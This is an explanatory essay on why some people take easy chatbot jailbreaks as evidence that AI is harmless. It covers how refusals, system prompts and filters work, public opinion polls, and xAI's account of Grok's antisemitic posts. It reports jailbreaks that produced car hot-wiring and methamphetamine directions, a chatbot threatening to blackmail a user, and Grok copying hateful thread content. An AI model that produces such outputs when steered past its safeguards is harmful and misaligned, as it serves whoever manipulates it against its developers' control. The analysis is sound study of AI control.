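# Why some people take easy AI jailbreaks as a sign that AI is harmless

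## What a jailbreak shows, and two ways of reading it

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to produce something its developer has trained or set it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to install software the manufacturer has blocked. People usually jailbreak a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT with plain text. For example, a user might type a prompt that gets it to give directions for hot-wiring a car, which OpenAI meant to prevent. Writing such a prompt can take skill, though sometimes a few words are enough.

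People draw opposite conclusions from easy jailbreaks. Some see an easily tricked machine that anyone can steer and infer that AI is harmless, which is the reassuring reading. Others see a company that cannot make its own product follow the rules and infer that control over AI is weak, which is the warning reading. Governments have taken an interest too. The US government has run a covert test of chatbots, and in June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to an export control that banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a blog post.

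### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to produce more text of the same kinds. That text includes chemistry lessons, crime stories and racist rants, so the raw model can produce all of these. Developers later add safeguards that lead the chatbot to refuse some requests. A safeguard is any measure for stopping an AI system from producing or doing something harmful, and chatbot developers use several at once.

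A model learns to refuse mostly in further training, when people rate its answers and the training process adjusts it towards the kind of answer they rated well (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Raters score a polite refusal above a bomb recipe, and after enough examples the model also refuses similar requests. The developer supplies these examples instead of writing code that forbids bomb recipes, and hopes the model generalises from them correctly. The cases where it hasn't are hard to find until somebody stumbles on one.

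Developers therefore attack their own models, collect the attacks that work and train the model to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Even many examples may not be enough. When Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence, it had to find and correct about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and clever users could still get round the training.

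Another layer is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before the user's first message to set out how the model should behave. Developers can change it quickly, but it doesn't control the model's behavior precisely. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make a string of antisemitic remarks. Musk tried changing the system prompt without success and complained that the problem lay deeper, in the underlying model. Episodes like this are control failures, events in which an AI system does what those responsible for it meant to prevent, whether or not a user prompted it. A jailbreak is a control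 failure that a user deliberately causes.

Developers also put separate filters around the model, which check its inputs and outputs and block whatever looks harmful. Some companies also watch for patterns of misuse and close the accounts behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Because every layer misses some attacks, developers combine several in the hope that one will catch what another lets through.

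The stack of safeguards holds better than it did, but people who try hard can still get past it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, and one crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher who has spent two years attacking such systems attributed the improvement mainly to developers' effort and spending rather than to more capable models. Robustness varied a great deal between companies and between subjects. Each time the defenders made progress, attackers developed more sophisticated methods.

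### Three questions inside "is it harmless?"

Someone who asks whether an AI system is harmless may be asking about its capability, its disposition, or who controls it. Capability is what the system can do when it tries or is told to. Disposition is what it tends to do when nobody is steering it. Control is about who can decide what it does, including whether they can correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction in its chapter on loss of control. It separates the abilities a system would need to escape human control from any propensity (its word for disposition) to use them that way, and adds the setting in which the system is deployed as a further factor.

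The three can easily vary independently. A system might be very capable and have no tendency to do harm when left alone, yet still obey whoever gave it the latest instruction. Another might tend to behave badly but be unable to do much harm. The same report mentions an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin them. Nobody had intended that output, so it is some evidence of the chatbot's disposition, but whether the chatbot could have done any of those things is a question about capability.

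The hot-wiring directions show that ChatGPT is at least capable of producing text of this sort, though it may be able to do much more. A person would have to check whether the directions would start a car. The directions show very little about disposition, because the user went out of their way to get them, and that doesn't show what the system does when nobody is pushing it. The plainest lesson is about control, since a stranger got ChatGPT to give an answer that OpenAI had decided it should not give.

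So a jailbreak is mainly evidence about the developer's control. It lets the user decide what the AI does instead of the developer, but it doesn't show that nobody can direct the AI. Most of the disagreement between the two readings starts here. People who find jailbreaks reassuring focus on the fact that a person was still directing the AI, while people who find them alarming focus on it being the wrong person.

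### The reassuring reading

Written out with nothing left implicit, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary people easily get the system past its rules.
2. What anyone can steer has no aims of its own.
3. What falls for such simple tricks cannot do much.
4. It has happened many times without disaster.

So AI is harmless.

Only the first step describes what happened in the jailbreak. Step 2 moves from control to disposition, which fits everyday experience with tools, since a hammer goes where the hand sends it and nobody worries about what it wants. Step 3 moves from control to capability, using the rule of thumb that a person who falls for every trick is unlikely to be a mastermind. Step 4 relies on the record of harm so far instead of the jailbreak, much as one might judge a road by how many people have died on it.

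These steps are worth taking seriously, but a person can be right that chatbots have no aims and wrong that they can do little, or the other way round, so the sections below test each step separately. The claim "The chatbots that people have jailbroken so far are harmless" also needs much less evidence than "AI is harmless", and someone who says the second may, if pressed, mean only the first.

In 2023 two specialists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, made an argument similar to step 2. They argue that AI will stay much easier to control than people are, and they rejected the idea that jailbreaks show AI is hard to control, arguing that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". In the discussion under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, a critic who agreed with parts of their essay admitted they didn't really understand this point. Another participant explained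 that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, because the AI is not jailbreaking itself, so the examples show people keeping control of the model. This claim is narrower than the popular one. Belrose and Pope were answering people who treat jailbreaks as evidence that AI will escape human control altogether, and one can accept their answer while still thinking that a system that obeys every stranger is dangerous.

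### The warning reading

The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 gave the warning reading its standard example. OpenAI had put a great deal of work into keeping the chatbot from saying offensive or dangerous things, using the best training methods its staff knew. Within days users had it explaining how to hot-wire cars and cook methamphetamine. Much of the press treated the episode as a story about offensive chatbots. The warning reading needs no view on how bad the outputs were:

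1. The developer tried hard to stop the system from producing certain things.
2. Ordinary people soon got it to produce them anyway.
3. So the developer's methods do not reliably settle what the system does.
4. Developers have no clearly better method in hand, and they are building more capable systems, some of them for work in which a single failure could be very costly.

So control over AI is weak, and the weakness will matter more as AI improves.

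The triviality of the content strengthens the argument, because a company that could have kept its chatbot from discussing methamphetamine would have done so, if only to avoid embarrassment. The argument holds even if patching sometimes works. Developers may well get chatbots to the usual standard of computer security, where a few determined people can break in and everybody else uses the product as intended. That standard is tolerable as long as each break-in does little damage, but it would not be for a system whose first serious failure was a disaster, or for one that behaved well only while someone was watching.

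The first two steps describe events, and step 3 follows from them fairly directly. The argument depends most on step 4, which is partly a forecast. Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect safeguards to improve faster than the stakes rise, and the falling success rate of attacks gives that view some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns against conflating present misbehaviour with the gravest scenarios. A system that escaped everyone's control would need much greater capabilities than those examined for the report and would have to use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight, neither of which a jailbreak involves.

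Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind today's AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Bengio had spent a year debating people who dismiss catastrophic risk from AI, and the essay answers their arguments in turn. It mentions jailbreaks only in passing. Bengio objects that the sceptics offer many reasons for calm, but none of them can point to a technical method that demonstrably controls even the advanced systems of 2024, let alone systems smarter than people. Bengio's explanation, which also accounts for why refusals are so patchy, is that engineers directly design only how a system learns, not how it behaves, and what it learns is too complex and opaque for them to rule out surprises.

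In the essay, Bengio also argues that because the worst outcomes include human extinction, we should want very strong evidence before deciding that there is nothing to worry about. He finds that many "no worry" arguments are confident intuitions without a chain of reasoning behind them. The burden of proof may be the deepest difference between the two camps. Someone who assumes AI is harmless will treat a silly jailbreak as one more sign that all is well, while someone who wants positive proof of control will see it as a failed proof. For Bengio, the capabilities and intentions of future systems matter most. A jailbreak reveals little about their intentions and shows only a minimum level of capability, but it is a visible, repeatable example that supports the claim that nobody has a reliable method for controlling AI.

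### Does a jailbreak uncover the system's real character?

A stronger version of the warning reading treats jailbreaks as evidence about a model's disposition, as well as about control over it. MIRI says jailbreaks often turn up within hours of a new model's release, and counts them among its reasons for thinking that a chatbot's friendly manner is no guide to what lies underneath. MIRI writes in its memo that behind the assistant persona that AIs "are trained to fake" there is "an ocean of poorly-understood, complex ...". If that is right, a jailbreak reveals some of the behavior that the polite persona hides.

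*Stop calling it "jailbreaking" ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against this picture. It describes a language model as a vast set of patterns drawn from human writing, both kind and hateful, and says that the user's text determines which patterns come out. Training with human feedback makes one character, the careful and law-abiding assistant, easy to reach and hard to leave. A user who gets past the assistant has reached a different character, which is no truer than the first. The post compares this to a solid object whose shadow changes shape when the lamp moves, though no single shadow is the object. It objects to the word "jailbreaking" because the word suggests that the assistant was holding a truer character prisoner.

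Several readers of the post disagreed. One replied that "jailbreak" never implied a prisoner, since people use it in the same sense as for phones. Another accepted that nothing inside the model changes during a jailbreak but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the potential was there all along, this commenter argued, a "jailbroken" model should be called "misaligned", meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. The commenter added that good conduct that gives way under hostile input is not really alignment.

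The objection seems right about character, at least in that one strange answer cannot show which of a model's many possible voices is the real one. This counts against MIRI's ocean metaphor. It counts equally against readers who are reassured because they take the pliable, eager-to-please machine on the screen for the true nature of AI, since that is one more voice. The objection doesn't affect the argument about control, because OpenAI wanted the careful assistant every time and users could get something else. The post even claims that this kind of training can never fully close off the other characters. If so, that is one of the better premises for the warning reading.

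## How common the reassuring reading is

No published survey or experiment seems to have asked people what they conclude about AI from an easy jailbreak, so any figure for how many find it reassuring is a guess from indirect evidence. Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, whether it will take their jobs and whether it might threaten human survival, and researchers have surveyed how people think chatbots work. To learn how many people find jailbreaks reassuring, researchers would have to show people one and ask what they make of it. Ideally, they would show it to a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare how dangerous the two halves think AI is.

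Polls can still provide indirect evidence of how common the reassuring reading is, because they measure beliefs fairly close to its conclusion that AI is harmless. If few people think AI is harmless, few can have reached that belief through jailbreaks. But this limits only the strongest version of the reading. Someone who fears for their job may still look at a jailbroken chatbot and conclude that AI will never take over the world, and a general question about concern would count that person as worried. Polls also can't show how people formed their beliefs, and many of those who think AI is harmless may never have heard of a jailbreak.

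Some people do react to jailbreaks in roughly this way. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about chatbots from Reddit, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2025, and used a language model to sort the risks that users described. One user found it hilarious how easily the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could be made to misbehave. Another seemed to think better of Mistral, a French competitor, because it would write gore and sex scenes. In these remarks, neither user called AI harmless, and the researchers took the DeepSeek user to be pointing out an obvious design flaw. The category that includes jailbreaks made up about 9% of the risks, but it also covers service disruptions, so the figure doesn't measure how much people talk about jailbreaks. Reddit users who post about chatbots are also not representative of the public.

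### Why people dismissed the risk in 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most Americans agreed with it in polls. The best evidence on those who disagreed comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed (342 people) into themes.

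The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. Two less common themes are closer to the reassuring reading. In 8.8% of the explanations, people wrote that AI would stay under human control, and in 5.0% that it couldn't cause harm, usually because it lacked feelings, intelligence or independence. Since 31.2% of the sample disagreed, these themes account for about 2.7% and 1.6% of everyone in the study, or roughly 30 and 17 people. One explanation could count towards both themes, so together they make up at most a little over 4% of the sample.

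These are the shares of people who gave the reason unprompted. More would probably have agreed with it if asked. The researchers also coded only what people wrote explicitly, and they didn't code explanations from people who agreed with the statement or had no view. So 3% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many people trust that AI will stay under control.

Nobody in the study was asked about jailbreaks, but some of their answers contain parts of the reassuring argument. One person wrote that AI would "only do as programed", which is close to inferring that AI has no aims because it obeys. Another couldn't get Apple's assistant Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off, which resembles inferring that AI is weak because it falls for simple tricks. A third had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out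 that 39 years had gone by. Some people therefore reason in these ways about AI in general, and some of them probably apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks.

However, one respondent's answer shows why guessing is risky. This person was sure that companies can control exactly what their AI does, because most of them had filtered out illegal and sexual content. A jailbreak should be bad news to someone who thinks that way. Others who say that AI is under our control may mean only that some human gives the orders, which a jailbreak would seem to confirm. Most of the answers that Rethink Priorities quotes are too short to tell which the writer meant.

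The study has other weaknesses. The sample was not weighted to match the American population, and the researchers warn that people may make up reasons afterwards to explain a gut reaction. The study also dates from 2023, when chatbots could do far less than they can today.

### What people expect to go wrong

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) came closest to asking the public about jailbreaks, but deliberately left them out. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 960 Americans, nearly all of them between 7 and 13 August 2025, using a catalogue of ways AI systems had failed in real incidents. They dropped the entry on weakness against hostile prompts, which jailbreakers exploit, because it overlapped with two others, malicious use and the failure of safety guardrails.

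That left twelve kinds of failure, and the researchers wrote two short scenarios for each. They used a made-up chatbot called Waso so that participants' opinions of ChatGPT would not affect their answers. In one scenario, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts. Each participant saw a single scenario. About half read only the set-up and described what might go wrong, while the others also read about the failure and rated how likely it was. Everyone then described a possible consequence, rated its likelihood and said who should deal with the harms of AI.

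One scenario described a jailbreak without calling it one. In it, players of a Waso adventure game use a forum to swap strategies for getting the game to produce sexual stories involving children. Because the survey had 48 versions, only about 20 people read that account of the failure, which is far too few to draw conclusions about the public.

People who had to predict a failure mostly thought of bad answers. Some 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, where a chatbot makes up false information. They rarely brought up malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. That might look like confidence that nobody will do much harm with a chatbot, but the researchers suggest a duller explanation. Most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, and people may not readily picture themselves as the villain. When participants read about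 failures that came from how people use AI, they tended to rate them as more likely than other kinds. (Not all of these were sinister. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays called it very likely.)

People answer differently when asked about safety. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025, found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Asked to explain why in their own words, people mainly said that AI gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that there is too little control and regulation. Someone inclined to the warning reading would see a jailbreak as a sign of the last two problems. The most likely reason for the difference is that people think of wrong recipes when asked about a dinner recipe, and of criminals when asked why AI is unsafe.

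The Carnegie Mellon participants also tended to rate physical harms, such as injury and death, as less likely than other harms. People who thought chatbots were harmless toys would answer this way, but so would people familiar with past incidents, because physical harm was the rarest kind in the incidents the researchers had studied. Some participants may also have been thinking of their own caution. One said they had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a guest with an allergy, because a mistake could be fatal.

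When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9% of people named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named users. People could name more than one, and 29.5% wanted some kind of joint effort. Many of them see AI's failures as something for companies and governments to fix, which fits the warning reading better than the reassuring one. But the question was about potential harms in general, and someone who thinks companies should prevent hallucinations might still put all the blame on a user who deliberately gets a chatbot to break its rules.

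The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. Of the participants, 93% used at least one generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a 2025 Pew Research Center figure that Li and colleagues cite. More than half of the users called themselves proficient. Opinions grew more favourable with use, and 42.9% of the comments on AI's impact were wholly positive. If anything, the participants were probably calmer about AI than the general public.

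### Concern about AI in general

The longest-running series comes from Pew, which asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 were more concerned than excited. Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. The jump roughly coincides with the arrival of ChatGPT and its first jailbreaks. So much else changed in that period that the jump can't show that jailbreaks frighten people, but the series also shows no sign of jailbreaks calming the public in large numbers.

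Small differences in the question change the figures a lot. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% thought it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer options, because 52% of Gallup's respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while Quinnipiac reported only more harm, more good and no opinion (13%).

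People express more worry when asked about control. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. This suggests that few of them regard control as settled. It doesn't show that they think control is slipping, and it is easy to say yes to a question like that.

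The Quinnipiac researchers also asked people to choose between two fears. More Americans were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Someone in the 52% might well accept the second step of the reassuring argument, that chatbots have no aims of their own and do what people tell them, but still worry that some of those people are criminals. To them, a jailbreak would be a small example of the misuse they fear.

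The question made people choose between two dangers, so some who picked the other one may also fear autonomous AI. When CBS News asked about that danger separately, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in the Bentley-Gallup research, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. People this suspicious of AI companies seem more likely to see a jailbreak as another corporate failure than as proof that the product is safe, though this is a guess. Distrust can also lead people to the reassuring reading. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are may enjoy seeing a silly trick work on one.

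### Before and after the control failures of 2026

A series of control failures became public between June and November 2026, including the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Concern about AI should have fallen if such failures reassure people and risen if they alarm them. Several pollsters had asked Americans the same question earlier.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
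| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The March figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Both changes are too small to mean much, and Pew finished interviewing in June, before most of the failures.

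*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two rounds of interviews with mostly the same adults. The centre interviewed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 of them took part both times. The share who expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative went from 42% to 39%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no real change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, also within the margin of error.

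The survey did detect a change in opinion about data centres. Over the same four months, opposition to new ones in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. So Americans were rethinking some things about AI, but apparently not whether it would be good or bad for the country. Fieldwork ended on 19 July, and the results don't reflect reactions to anything after that.

Other polls suggest that worry is rising. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had been 40% in 2023. Yearly figures can't show in which month opinion changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

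In YouGov's poll of 9 to 11 May, reported in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 71% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The two pollsters used different panels of respondents, which may explain the whole gap, so the lower figure doesn't show that a summer of control failures calmed people down.

Even a clear shift in answers to a repeated question could not be attributed to one event, because Americans were also hearing about job losses, data centres and an election campaign during the same months. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI because of jobs looks the same in a poll as someone who does so after reading about a jailbreak.

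Party politics matters too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, survey respondents' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which seems a likelier cause than the chatbots' behavior.

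In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence stayed at about 46% throughout because two large changes cancelled each other out. Similarly, if control failures alarmed some people and reassured as many others, the national figure would stay flat while both readings spread. The flat poll results therefore can't show that the failures had no effect, or that the reassuring reading is rare. Nobody has run an experiment comparing people who saw a jailbreak with people who didn't. It would avoid this problem, since both groups would have lived through the same news.

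### A minority view of unknown size

People who think AI is harmless should be among those who give the most optimistic answers in polls, and that group is never a majority. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 25% were not worried about a threat to human survival. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 18% expected a positive impact on the country. Pew found that 9% were more excited than concerned. Most people in these groups probably think AI is worth having without thinking it is harmless. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans or autonomous AI doing harm, only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, although others might have chosen that answer if it had been listed.

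So "AI is harmless" looks like a minority view in the United States, and the people who reached it because of jailbreaks must be a smaller minority, though nobody has measured how much smaller. These figures don't rule out that the milder version is fairly common. In that version, a jailbreak convinces someone that AI will never act against people on its own, but they still worry about fraud or their job. All of these polls were of Americans, so they don't show how people elsewhere see it.

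The reading may also be more common among the people who see the most jailbreaks. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, who were as likely to expect a positive impact as a negative one. Heavy users presumably come across more jailbreaks, their own or other people's. But people who like AI use it more in the first place, so jailbreaks didn't necessarily make them optimistic. Many regular users are also uneasy, and 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI. Still, a researcher looking for the reassuring reading would do well to start with people who use chatbots every day.

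## Taking obedience for harmlessness

The second step of the reassuring argument is that a system anyone can steer has no aims of its own and is therefore safe. This reasoning could go wrong in two places. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions today might pursue something nobody asked for tomorrow, and a machine with no aims can still do harm for whoever directs it, as a loaded gun can for whoever picks it up.

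### How people think chatbots work

How natural this step feels probably depends on what people think happens inside a chatbot. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about this, weighting the sample to match the population. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post analysing the dataset they released, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but most people didn't know how chatbots do this.

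| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did it learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it responds? | It guesses the next words from patterns it has learned (correct) | 28% |
| | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
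| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Frequent chatbot users and college graduates did better on the question of how chatbots learn, while older people were more likely to choose the programmers' rules. But regular users did no better on the question of what happens when a chatbot responds, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% the database. The answers to that question add up to 100%, which suggests that people with no idea had to guess. Since 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, some who chose the database may hold no firm belief about it.

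Nobody asked these people about jailbreaks, so any link between their beliefs and the reassuring reading is an inference, though it seems a fairly natural one. Someone who thinks programmers wrote the chatbot's rules would see a jailbreak as a bug. They would assume that the programmers forgot a rule or wrote one badly, and that somebody will soon fix it. If they think of the chatbot as a database instead, a jailbreak looks like a hidden page. They would assume that someone had put the directions for hot-wiring a car in there and the user found a way to open the page. Neither a bug nor a page has aims, so a person with either picture in mind hardly needs an argument to conclude that the chatbot has none.

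Neither picture fits a chatbot that learned to refuse from examples. When it fails, its developers usually have no faulty line of code to find and no index of what else it might produce. This makes a jailbreak more worrying than an ordinary bug, because after fixing the known case, developers still know little about whether similar prompts will work.

However, the mistaken pictures don't necessarily reassure people. Someone who thinks programmers write all the rules could be angry at them for writing bad ones. The correct answer can reassure people too, since "it only guesses the next word" is a common reason for thinking that chatbots can't be dangerous. So teaching people how chatbots work might not change how they interpret a jailbreak. The survey also covered attitudes to AI, and someone could use the public dataset to check whether people who believe the database explanation worry less.

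### A guard who believes every story

Imagine a warehouse night guard who means no harm and would be sorry if any stock were stolen. The owner has said to admit only staff, but the guard opens the gate to anyone with a good story, such as a driver who has lost the paperwork or an inspector who left their badge at home. Someone who talks their way in has learned something reassuring about the guard's character, but the owner would still be foolish to call the warehouse secure.

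A system is steerable if someone can get it to do what they ask. It is controlled if the people responsible for it can decide what it does, even when others push the other way. The guard, who obeys everyone, is steerable, but for that reason the owner does not control him. People easily confuse the two because control requires some steering, and an owner whose guard ignored all instructions would have no control either. Someone who sees a chatbot do as it is told is therefore seeing part of what control requires, but control also requires that the chatbot not obey just anyone.

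Belrose and Pope's defence of jailbreaks supports the popular argument only up to a point. They were right that a human is directing the model during a jailbreak. But "humans are in control" can mean that the developer decides what the model does or that any user does, and in the second case, safety depends on who the user is.

Someone other than the user may be steering a chatbot. If the chatbot reads a web page or a thread of social media posts before it answers, whoever wrote that text can also influence the answer.

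### Why the trickster gets the blame

When a jailbreak produces something ugly, people tend to attribute it to whoever typed the prompt rather than to the machine. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the underlying intuition that a voluntary human act seems to break the causal chain. If a homeowner leaves a ladder in the garden and a burglar climbs it, the ladder made the burglary possible, but most people would say that the burglar caused it.

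Psychologists have found much the same pattern in ordinary judgments. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) gave people sequences of events that ended badly and asked how far each key event was a cause and how much blame it deserved. In one experiment, people rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. In a jailbreak, the user's prompt is the obvious intentional action. The developer made its choices about training and filters earlier and didn't intend the result.

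People looking for someone to blame tend to overlook the machine. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), "social perceivers blame people, not physics", and before they blame anyone for a bad outcome they must establish that an agent caused it. Children do this from about age five. A person who sees a chatbot as just a machine will therefore look for a human to blame. The most immediate candidate is usually the jailbreaker, whose involvement is often proven by a screenshot.

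Cushman (2008) found that people judged whether an act was wrong mainly by what the person believed and wanted, while their judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had actually caused the harm. A jailbreaker both wants the output and causes it. Cushman also found that people who tried to cause harm and failed were blamed less if the harm then came about independently than if it never happened, even though their intentions were equally bad. This suggests that a second cause can reduce the blame someone would otherwise receive, and perhaps a jailbreaker reduces the blame on a careless company in the same way. That is speculative, since the experiments were not about AI, and Cushman's would-be wrongdoers meant to do harm, while a developer whose safeguards fail does not.

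Foreseeability, the other factor that Lagnado and Channon studied, should shift some blame back to the developer. Users jailbroke ChatGPT in its first days, so nobody who has launched a chatbot since can be very surprised by a jailbreak. Similarly, an owner who knows that the guard believes every story has less excuse for the tenth theft than for the first. People do see some of this, since few respondents to the Carnegie Mellon survey named users when asked who should deal with AI's harms.

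Blaming the user who tricked an AI is often fair, but it's a mistake to think this settles how risky the AI is. A court can rightly convict a burglar who fooled a guard, and the warehouse will be just as easy to enter the next night. Likewise, "the user made it do that" may fully answer a complaint about one offensive reply, but it doesn't show what the next user will be able to get from the AI.

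### How xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler on X, the social network owned by xAI. Over the following weeks, Musk and xAI gave several explanations involving rather different causes.

On 9 July, Musk replied "Exactly" to a claim that people had prompted Grok's hate speech, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok’s Hate Speech Came From It Being ‘Too Eager’*. PolitiFact quotes the rest of his reply, in which he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and said xAI was dealing with it. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* interprets this as an attempt to shift the blame to rogue users. It adds that Grok's web version had given a similar explanation the day before. Grok's explanation doesn't confirm Musk's, since a chatbot can produce a plausible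 account of its own behaviour without any information about the cause.

Some users surely were trying to provoke Grok, but manipulation explains only part of what happened. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, the trouble started when users asked about recent floods in Texas, and particularly when they asked Grok to respond to posts that seemed to celebrate the deaths. Asking a chatbot to comment on a nasty post takes no trickery. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) adds that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting. A good part of the episode was therefore a control failure but not a jailbreak.

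Musk next blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, and xAI gave more detail late on Friday 11 July. It said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible and identified three: to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some circumstances and follow whatever came earlier in the thread, including hate speech.

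If xAI's explanation is right, Grok was "too compliant" at least partly because the company had mistakenly told it to copy the tone of strangers' posts. xAI then needed most of a day to find the problem and take the chatbot offline. The compliance was itself a failure of control, so it is poor evidence that Grok was under control. xAI had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed a "rogue employee", as Gold recalled in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. By xAI's own account, then, an employee, ordinary users and people whose posts Grok copied had all steered it in ways the company didn't want, within about two months.

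In a letter quoted in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), a bipartisan group of US lawmakers asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that Grok's antisemitic posts reflected patterns in its training data and in the model itself, and not merely poor moderation. xAI's head of legal affairs replied that an "unintended update" was to blame and that the posts were "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported in August. Grok's own account on X had also called the episode a bug.

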